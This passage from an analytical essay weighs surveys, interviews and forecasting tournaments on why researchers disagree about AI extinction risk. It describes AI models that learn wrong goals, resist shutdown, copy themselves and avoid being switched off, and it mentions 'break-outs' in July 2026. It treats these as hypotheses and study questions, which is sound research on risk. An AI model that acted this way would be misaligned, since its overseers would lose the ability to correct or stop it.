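Out of 100 collaborations, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 cross the divide, so about 83% stay within a camp overall. The figure for each camp is lower because all 17 mixed collaborations count against both camps. It is about 73% for safety researchers (47 out of 64) and about 68% for ethics researchers (36 out of 53). If people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, about half of the collaborations would have crossed the divide.

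This calculation allows for only two groups, but 51% of the authors in the network had used the keywords of both camps, and Roytburg and Miller classify them as mixed. To get 83.1%, they must have either left these authors out or assigned each of them to one side. Either way, the figure makes the field look more neatly divided than it is.

Their other main finding suggests that a few people hold the field together, but it is weaker than it sounds. They write in the abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the camps, but the figure in the results section is for authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When the camp labels were shuffled at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of the effect comes from a few people having a great many co-authors, as in almost any science.

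A better measure of separation in the same study is the share of pairs, each with one safety and one ethics researcher, who are connected by a chain of at most five co-authorships. The share was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. The divide is real, but moderate by this measure.

The divide between the safety and ethics camps also doesn't separate people who fear extinction from people who don't, since many members of the "safety" camp in the network may never have written about extinction. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reclassified 4,317 of the same papers using a narrower definition of safety. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, only 27% still qualified. Another 31% were about reliability, such as making image recognition work in bad weather, and 32% were general machine learning that happened to use words like "safe". The two classifications agreed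 much better on ethics, at 81%.

Roytburg and Miller's 6,442 papers are 6% of the 102,329 they started with. They mention this figure only in passing, but it matters more to this dispute than any other. Even on a generous definition, Gebru's and Hubinger's subjects together make up only this share of the papers, so the two researchers do not represent two halves of AI research. Most AI researchers work on something else, and signatures, prizes and famous quarrels give little information about what they think.

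Coauthors do not necessarily share opinions either. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun would count as close collaborators in any coauthorship network, and their joint review is one of the best-known papers in the field, but LeCun rejects the warnings of human extinction that Bengio and Hinton have endorsed.

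## Whether researchers who reject the warning know the safety literature

Most AI researchers don't publish on AI safety or ethics, and many know little about either subject. People who warn of extinction often say this lack of knowledge is why their colleagues are not more worried. Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, made the argument in a 2021 paper on what he calls AI risk denialism. In a passage that Field quotes, he says that AI researchers are usually experts in one branch, such as computer vision or knowledge representation. He argues that this doesn't make them experts in safety, just as writing software doesn't make someone an expert in cybersecurity.

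The comparison is partly fair, since many good programmers write insecure code. But a security specialist can settle an argument with a programmer by breaking into his program. Safety researchers can now do something similar for step 2 of the extinction argument, by showing that a model has learned the wrong goal, though nobody can do so for step 4, in which people lose control and die.

Yampolskiy's argument also applies to the researchers who warn of extinction. Hinton and Bengio had spent their careers on neural networks, not on safety, when they changed their minds in 2023, so if that background gives LeCun no authority to dismiss the danger, they also lacked the authority to warn of it.

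### What Field asked

Field's survey is the most direct test of the charge. He ran it during a fellowship at ERA, a Cambridge programme for AI safety research. Most of the 1,090 people he emailed had published at the NeurIPS conference. He added about 100 doctoral students in machine learning, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the ERA fellowship. The ERA fellows made up most of the safety researchers among his 111 respondents.

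Field gave respondents four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, and asked how well they knew each one. Each list ranged from general to specialised terms. The possible answers were "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well".

| Term | Barely knew it (academics) | Barely knew it (all respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% | 0% |
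| Logistic regression | 0% | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimization | 26% | 43% |
| Markov random fields | 44% | 41% |
| The AI alignment problem | 30% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 63% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 70% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 80% | 77% |

"Barely knew it" combines the two lowest answers. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI system should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. It plays little part in current work on language models, so a researcher could follow that work closely without knowing the term.

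In Field's survey, 21% of experts knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. In the abstract, Field wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it, and people usually quote that claim. Another 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Field does not publish those last two answers separately, so the share who had heard of instrumental convergence was at least 37% and may have been much higher. The shares who knew other ideas well or fairly well were 47% for the alignment problem, 23% for scalable oversight and 8% for coherent extrapolated volition.

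He then asked people to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He had taken the statements from objections that AI researchers raised in earlier interviews. Eight of them appear below, slightly shortened, with each group's average score.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
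| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
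| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that people who expected AI to remain a tool were more likely to think that the risks were overstated and that somebody could always switch a bad system off. They also tended to want AGI sooner and to know fewer of the safety terms. Field calls their view of AI the "controllable tool" view and contrasts it with the "uncontrollable agent" view. People with the second view tended to expect AI to have self-preservation drives and to be concerned about catastrophe.

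These are clusters of statements, not two camps of people. Since 77% of respondents said researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said those risks were overstated, at least 20% said both. The two views are compatible, because a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want someone to work on it. The average academic was near the middle of the scale on most of the statements that are supposed to divide the field.

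Respondents from industry were the group most inclined to call the risks overstated, but they disagreed more strongly than the safety researchers did with the claim that safety work wastes time. There were only about 14 of them, so the difference may be due to chance, but their answers do not seem to show contempt for safety research.

### How much ignorance explains

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the alignment literature than from disagreeing with it. His main evidence is a correlation of −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated. This means the two answers share about 5% of their variation. A respondent whose familiarity was one standard deviation above average scored the statement about a quarter of a point lower on the five-point scale. With 111 respondents, the margin of error puts the correlation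 between about −0.40 and −0.05. Field calls the link strong in his conclusion, but it is weak by any usual standard.

He also gives a comparison that sounds more impressive. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% (about four of 26) agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest (about 35 of 85).

Some of those 26 were probably safety researchers, who know the term from their work. The averages Field publishes for safety researchers, such as 1.29, 1.57 and 4.71, are all multiples of one seventh, so they must come from about seven people. Their average of 1.29 on the off switch means their seven scores added up to nine. Since the lowest possible score is 1, none of them can have agreed by giving a 4 or a 5.

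If all seven also knew the term "scalable oversight", excluding them leaves 19 people who knew it, four of whom (21%) agreed. The gap with everybody else then shrinks from 26 percentage points to 20. A gap that large between groups this small would occur by chance about one time in ten.

The correlation may depend even more on the same few people. If all seven knew instrumental convergence well, the correlation among everyone else would be −0.1 or closer to zero, according to a rough calculation from the published averages and percentages. The apparent pattern among AI researchers could be mostly a difference between the seven people from a safety fellowship and everyone else.

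Field's other comparison is even weaker. Of the people who knew instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it. The first group had only about two dozen people, so chance alone would often produce a difference that large.

Field also cites the 77% who said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. He takes this to show that most experts accept the premises of safety research but have not read it. But it also shows that they did not need to read it to be concerned. If 77% agreed with the statement and 63% barely knew instrumental convergence, at least 40% of the sample did both, which is a clear majority of those who barely knew the idea.

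### Which comes first

Any remaining link may arise because worry leads researchers to read the safety literature. The ERA fellows presumably applied to a safety programme because they already thought the subject mattered, then learned more of its vocabulary there. Field surveyed each person only once, so his figures cannot show whether the worry or the reading came first.

Another possibility is that sceptics are unconcerned and don't know the safety literature because they doubt that existing methods can produce AGI. On the statement that these methods can, safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. This is a disagreement about machine learning, a subject on which the sceptics have read a great deal. Someone who thinks that today's methods cannot lead to AGI has little reason to worry about controlling it or to read about how to control it. That would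 be a technical judgement about step 1, and reading about instrumental convergence would not change it.

Field did try to change what people knew. Midway through the survey, he assigned each respondent at random to read one of four short passages:

- an excerpt in which Stuart Russell sets out the alignment problem;
- an excerpt from Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about the dangers of other technologies;
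- a vivid scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*;
- a Wired news article about AI that mentions neither AGI nor existential risk, for comparison.

When respondents rated the nine statements again, their answers moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Aschenbrenner's scenario had about the same effect as the news article. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most plausible of the four, though it did not clearly change their minds either.

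Field's failure to find an effect is only weak evidence that ignorance isn't the main cause of scepticism. The reading took less than five minutes, which is too little to expect it to change an established view. Only 87 people got past it, or about 22 for each passage, so the study could have detected only a large effect.

Some of the readers' comments are more informative than the averages. One respondent objected that the author had just extended a line drawn through some past data, and wrote that by the same logic Moore's law would one day give us transistors smaller than the smallest length in physics. That reader had understood the passage and had a reason for rejecting it. Another wrote that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

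*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, an essay from the warning side of the debate, offers an explanation that fits these comments better than ignorance does. According to the essay, most people in machine learning assume that things go well by default and that nothing needs to change until there is overwhelming evidence to the contrary, rather than holding confident beliefs about why AI will go well. If that is right, the two sides disagree about who has the burden of proof, and a sceptic could read the whole safety literature and still say that the evidence is not overwhelming. This disagreement resembles Steinhardt's account of engineers and philosophers, and it would be harder to settle than one caused by a gap in someone's reading.

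### The charge in reverse

A critic could use the same survey to argue that people worry about AI because they don't understand it. The safety researchers surveyed knew somewhat less about standard machine learning than the other respondents, especially harder topics such as Markov random fields, which model many uncertain quantities that each depend on their neighbours. The respondents most concerned about AI were also slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts in general.

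That inference rests on the same seven or so safety researchers as the original, and it too cannot show whether weaker technical knowledge causes the worry or worried people spend their time studying something else. Markov random fields are also an older technique that many people who train neural networks never need, and 44% of the academics barely knew them.

The strangest result in the survey concerns empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on the training data. Nearly everyone who trains a neural network does this, yet 26% of the academics and 43% of all respondents barely knew the term. They almost certainly knew the idea, since they used it at work.

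The same may be true of instrumental convergence. In Field's sample, 51% agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, but only 37% knew even a little about the term. So at least 14% of respondents accepted something close to the idea while barely knowing the term. Decades before anyone coined it, the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* showed millions of people a computer that kills the crew who plan to disconnect it.

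Field's statement describes drives that emerge "spontaneously", which differs slightly from instrumental convergence, where the drives are means to some other goal. Someone who knows only the *Terminator* film may expect a machine that hates people, and may reasonably dismiss that. Field similarly blames cartoonish, *Terminator*-style versions of the argument for some of the disagreement. His questions measure whether people know the vocabulary, but not whether they have met a version of the argument worth answering.

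### Researchers who had hardly thought about it

In ESPAI, the much larger survey of AI authors, AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, a test that does not depend on vocabulary. The options ran from "very little", with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", to "a great deal", for people with a particular interest in the subject. Grace and colleagues report that only 10.3% chose "a great deal".

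The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5% for the whole sample. It was also 5% among people who had thought about the subject little or very little, and 9% among those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal.

The difference is consistent with people becoming more worried as they learn more, but it is too small to support the idea that ignorance explains scepticism. Researchers who could not remember ever thinking about the subject typically gave the same answer as the field as a whole. The gap between 5% and 9% is also small compared with the range among prominent figures, whose estimates run from roughly zero to 99% even though all of them have thought about the question a great deal.

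In these figures, the people who had thought longest about the danger gave the highest estimates. That is more awkward for critics who say that the warning is a confusion that clear thinking would remove, because they would expect those people to give the lowest. Critics can fairly reply that people who find the danger plausible keep thinking about it, while those who find it silly soon stop. The same reverse causation weakens Field's result, so anyone who raises this objection to one result has to accept it against the other. People may also have thought about the subject for a long time without having read about it.

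### What happened when somebody explained the argument

*Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) draws on interviews that give a better indication than surveys of familiarity of how sceptical researchers would respond if they heard the argument properly. Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released. Nearly all of them had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

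Gates put two arguments to all the researchers before they gave an opinion. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to prevent anyone from switching them off or limiting them. These are steps 2 and 3 of the extinction argument, so even researchers who didn't know the terms had heard those steps.

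Of the 95 people who gave a view on the alignment argument, which is central to the safety literature, 55 said at some point that it was valid. Thirty of those 55 had never heard of alignment before someone explained the argument to them.

The other 40 did not accept the argument, although they had just heard it from someone who knew it well and was willing to discuss it. Fifty-five accepted the argument about shutdown and 36 did not. The sceptics' most common reasons were that nobody would give a system an objective that led to such behaviour, and that people or other AI systems would be watching. LeCun had given Russell the first of these replies three years earlier. Researchers who warn of extinction have answers to both, but a person who gives these reasons has understood the argument and found what looks like a way to avoid its conclusion.

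Gates found that people who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were "weakly but fairly robustly" more sympathetic to the arguments. From the figures above, a little over 60% of those who had heard of alignment accepted the alignment argument, compared with a little over half of those who had not. This looks very much like Field's result, a real but small difference, and the causation could run in either direction. Believing that AGI would arrive at all mattered more. Gates calls this belief "approximately a prerequisite" for concern, which again suggests that much of the disagreement is about step 1.

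The interviews also offer a little evidence against the idea that only weaker researchers take the arguments seriously. People who accepted the arguments had a higher average h-index than those who rejected them, and tended to work at higher-ranked universities. The h-index measures a researcher's output and influence; an h-index of 20 means 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. But Gates, who describes the process as messy, looked through dozens of such comparisons without correcting for their number, and a few will look meaningful by chance. In the larger surveys, highly cited researchers were neither more nor less worried than others.

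Anyone who called an argument valid at any point was counted as accepting it, even if they also raised objections, which makes acceptance look higher. In a reply to a reader on the forum LessWrong, Gates explained that the invitation did not mention AI safety, but that very few people responded, which biased the sample towards friendly people. Such people may be readier to agree with an interviewer.

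The conversations seem to have affected people more than Field's reading passages did. Gates asked 58 of the 97 people whether they had changed their mind about something, and 24 (41%) said they had. That percentage is too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unmoved. If nobody else changed their mind, the share would be a quarter. Five or six months later, 42 of the 82 people who answered a follow-up email said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. They did not have to say which beliefs, so the figure does not show how many became more worried. Gates also found no reliable way to predict who would change their mind, though one might have expected this to be easy if the people who changed were simply the uninformed ones.

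### An audience before and after a lecture

In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk about the book at Harvard. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, partly with counterarguments that Kestin had collected from colleagues, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the views of 89 audience members at the start and end of the event. Most were not AI researchers, but the study shows how hearing the argument affects people who know different amounts about it.

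The main question was ESPAI's question about extinction or severe disempowerment, with the added assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges. The median answer rose from 40–60% before the talk to 60–80% afterwards.

| How much people had heard of the argument before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
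| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing. People who had heard less beforehand tended to change their views more over the evening. This fits with newcomers learning something, since the others had already taken the arguments into account.

It would also happen if newcomers were merely easier to persuade. No second audience spent an hour with LeCun, and one that did might well have moved just as far in the other direction. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker in front of them, though they answered anonymously. Soares both gave the lecture and co-wrote the study. The result shows that people who are new to the subject do not yet hold firm opinions, but it does not show that their new opinions were better.

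The estimates from before the talk are more relevant to the charge of ignorance. In them, Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between how much people had heard about the argument and how dangerous they thought AI was. After the talk, newcomers were more worried than people who had followed the subject for years.

This is the opposite of the pattern in Field's survey, but it doesn't refute it. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book that predicts human extinction, so newcomers who thought the idea ridiculous had presumably stayed at home. If they had come, familiarity and worry might have gone together as they did in Field's survey. Selection can also create such a correlation, for example when a fellowship supplies people who are both informed and worried.

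None of the people who described themselves as experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate some of Kestin's counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models grasp human values because they learn from human writing. That may be right, but two people are too few to show a trend, and "expert" here meant someone who had heard a great deal about the argument, whether or not they knew anything about machine learning.

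### Knowing a field and agreeing with it

A strong correlation between knowing the safety literature and believing the warning would not settle whether the knowledge led to the belief, because people tend to learn the vocabulary of subjects they already believe in. In homeopathy, "succussion" means the vigorous shaking of a remedy between dilutions. Most people who know that word probably believe in homeopathy, and most chemists have never come across it. A survey could find a very strong correlation between knowing the term and trusting the remedies, even though the chemists are right to reject them.

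In other cases, knowledge does produce concern. Early in 2020, people who knew what epidemiologists mean by a reproduction number were probably more worried about the new coronavirus than people who did not, and they had good reason to be. The two kinds of case would look the same in a survey, so telling them apart requires examining what the experts in each subject know. For AI safety, that means judging the experiments and arguments themselves. Sceptics who call the literature a private language still have to do this, as do people who warn of extinction and count how many sceptics have not learned the terms.

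The charge of ignorance is easiest to judge against a particular person. It plainly fails against LeCun, who argued about instrumental convergence with Russell in public, and against Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote an article with some of the forecasters they disagree with. It has more force against Jordan, who got Hinton's reason for worrying nearly backwards. It is probably true of many of the researchers in Field's survey, who had never had much reason to look into the subject, though most of them thought someone in their profession should.

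## Whether technical skill makes forecasts of AI risk better

Someone can know both machine learning and the safety literature well and still be bad at predicting what will happen. A virologist can explain how a virus enters a cell without knowing whether a government will close its schools in time. Building models, judging how societies respond and turning patchy evidence into a probability are separate skills, and forecasting extinction requires all of them.

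Most of the evidence comes from comparing people who know about AI with superforecasters, who have a proven forecasting record but usually know much less about the technology.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. By Williams's count, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the danger from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other sources. About 30 of them answered as experts on AI.

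The organisers could not easily pay people for accuracy on questions about 2100, and could never pay anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so for questions beyond 2030 they used *reciprocal scoring*. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best scored highest. The organisers also gave prizes for good written explanations. Participants worked in teams and revised their forecasts as they argued.

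Hadshar, who wrote a summary with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
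| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Unlike ESPAI's questions, which combine extinction with disempowerment, this one covers only extinction, so the experts' 3% is an estimate of the chance that almost everybody dies.

Four months of argument did little to close the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite a financial incentive to persuade others. In comments below the announcement, some participants blamed the format. One said that his team-mates were mostly anonymous usernames, and that he waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the subject by then. Another commenter pointed out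 that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer another explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody will be able to prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

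Participants with high reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other participants' forecasts, tended to give lower estimates of the danger. The best-scoring fifth of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 0.24%, but that fifth was five people, too few to show that better forecasters are less worried. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

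The tournament is also an imperfect test of whether technical skill improves forecasts. Its experts included well-published AI researchers and generalists from think tanks, and one participant, Peter McCluskey, wrote that he had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. About 42% of all the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The difference between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% may therefore be due as much to their social circles as to their knowledge of neural networks.

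A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that somebody builds AGI by 2070 and then to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The assumption should have removed most of this gap if the dispute had been about step 1 of the extinction argument, whether AI will come to exceed people. The tournament's sceptics therefore mostly doubted what would follow AGI, whereas many sceptical researchers doubt that it will come.

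### Eight weeks of argument about AI alone

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the case for AI risk, and that they could not absorb it in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other topics. FRI tested this charge of ignorance in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI, mainly safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff helped find the worried participants.

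The sceptics read a set of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with somebody from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

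The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This excluded a future in which people live on under the control of machines, so the wide gap cannot be explained by the sceptics having extinction in mind while the others were thinking of disempowerment.

At the end of the collaboration, each side could list the other's main arguments in much the same terms the other side used. This is strong evidence, at least for these 22 people, that the disagreement did not come from ignorance of the other side's arguments. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed one omission. The sceptics' summary left out the worried participants' first argument, that *survival* requires many things to go right.

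The omission matters because the sceptics' first argument was that *extinction* requires many things to go wrong. Multiplying the chances of the four steps outlined at the start makes extinction look unlikely. But suppose survival requires five things, such as solving alignment and persuading rival companies to slow down, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it. The chance of survival is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, and which one a person starts with depends on whether they think survival or disaster needs explaining.

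The groups agreed about more than their headline figures suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of the economy, and the worried group's median was 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that within the next thousand years AI would do severe harm, such as halving the population or making most people miserable, and the worried group gave 40%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, with a median of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

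### Questions that might settle it by 2030

Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to find *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. From about 250 suggestions, they chose 33 questions whose answers should be known by 2030. For each one, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability they would give to a catastrophe by 2100 if the answer was "yes".

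The best question for narrowing the disagreement between the two sides was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the wild. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median worried participant gave it 25%.

Answering the best question anybody found would do little to reduce the disagreement between one pair of participants, known by the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake began at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the answer was yes, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, so the gap would widen to 30.3 points. If it was no, Yael would drop to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to 19.2. The researchers combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance of yes, which makes the expected gap 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6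 points. The expected reduction is therefore only about one point, and it would come mainly from Yael becoming less worried if the answer was no.

The break-outs of July 2026 seem to partly support a positive answer, but an evaluator would still have to conclude that models can copy themselves and resist being switched off. Even then, the median sceptic's forecast of AI risk would rise only from 0.1% to 1%.

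The answers to some questions that sound important would have barely changed the forecasts. Learning whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year would not have changed the median estimate on either side. Four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence in different kinds of AI would not have changed it either, though instrumental convergence is the central idea of step 3. Some participants thought such demonstrations were too easy to produce, and one said that everything depended on who judged them.

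The most informative question for each group was whether the kind of experts it trusted would change their minds. The median worried participant's estimate would have fallen from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named safety researchers, among them Christiano, Soares and Nanda, had halved theirs. The median sceptic's estimate would not have changed in that case, but the sceptics would have responded to superforecasters changing their minds. This isn't necessarily tribal, since people reasonably trust those whose judgement they have found good before. But if both sides wait for the experts they trust to change their minds first, more debate is unlikely to bring agreement.

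### Who predicted AI progress

By 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On three tests of language models, the experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21% in mathematics, 25% in general knowledge and 44% in reading, while the superforecasters had given them 9%, 7% and 20%. AI also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given a chance of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across all four questions, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

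This is the best evidence that technical knowledge helps with forecasts about AI. But across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the typical member of either group did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. They were unusually worried as a group, with three-quarters giving at least a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

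| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
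| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, and two were almost exact. The same people were much worse at predicting how the world would react to AI. They underestimated what customers would pay and overestimated how many Americans would be alarmed. Step 4 of the extinction argument also needs judgements of this kind, and knowing about AI seems to have helped these forecasters less in making them.

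In 2025 FRI set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which makes new forecasts about AI every month. In its first rounds the public mostly expected less progress than the experts did. The median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's figure was 10%. Only 6% of the public expected AI to master the FrontierMath test by the end of 2030, compared with 23% of the experts. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, but where the two groups differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. The leaders of the big AI companies predicted much faster progress than the panel's experts did.

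The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both experts and superforecasters expected a larger impact from AI in spring 2026 than they had nine months earlier.

### From capability to extinction

The AI experts did better than the superforecasters on the tournament's four AI questions, so their 3% forecast for extinction may deserve more trust than the superforecasters' 0.38%. If the four questions were independent, the results would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. The questions are not independent, because anyone who underestimated language models was likely to get several of them wrong, but the results still give the experts' forecasts some support.

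These results support the experts' view of step 1. Someone who correctly predicts a mathematics score has shown an understanding of how fast models improve, but not of what goals a very capable model would have or whether people could stop it. When the superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose to 1%. A superforecaster convinced by the last few years that AGI is coming could therefore go from about 0.2% to 1% without changing any other opinion. Reaching the experts' 6%, or the 20% of the worried group in the later study, would require a different view of steps 2 to 4, which test scores cannot justify.

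One question in *Roots of Disagreement* shows how separate forecasts of AI's abilities are from forecasts of its risk. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median worried participant gave 10%. AI can now do this, so the sceptics were somewhat closer to the truth. But the median sceptic had said in advance that this result would not change their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, while the median worried participant would have become slightly less worried.

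The experts may also have done well on AI partly because specialists tend to expect a lot from the technology they work on. The tournament asked about climate technology too, and there the specialists did worse than the superforecasters. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. If specialists do tend to be optimistic about their own field, their forecasts will be more accurate when its technology does well.

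FRI found that participants who did best on the 38 settled questions were no more or less afraid of extinction than those who did worst. Among Epoch AI's forecasters, those who expected machines to do every job by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected this later.

Superforecasters' track records do not cover forecasts as far ahead as 2100 either. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most research on forecasting skill covers political events up to two years ahead. In one large contest that superforecasters dominated, the average question stayed open for 214 days, less than a hundredth of the time between a 2022 forecast and the end of the century.

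Step 4 needs political judgement. In *Roots of Disagreement*, the worried participants' median estimate of the chance that by 2030 the US government would require AI systems to be tested before release was 80%, while the sceptics' was 10%. If one group proves more accurate, experience in training neural networks is unlikely to be the reason.

### Whether the numbers can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor go further in a 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, arguing that governments should give these estimates no weight, whoever makes them.

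Insurers can estimate a driver's chance of crashing by counting crashes among millions of drivers of the same age. Extinction by AI has no such *reference class* of similar cases, and people who pick a substitute can get almost any answer they like. In *Roots of Disagreement*, the worried participants looked to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived on their continents, while the sceptics looked to how slowly the world usually changes.

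A probability can also come from a theory. Astronomers have no past human extinctions to count, but they can estimate the chance that an asteroid will cause one from the sizes and orbits of asteroids and the physics of impacts. AI researchers have no agreed theory of how advanced AI would behave, so they can't estimate the chance of extinction from AI in the same way.

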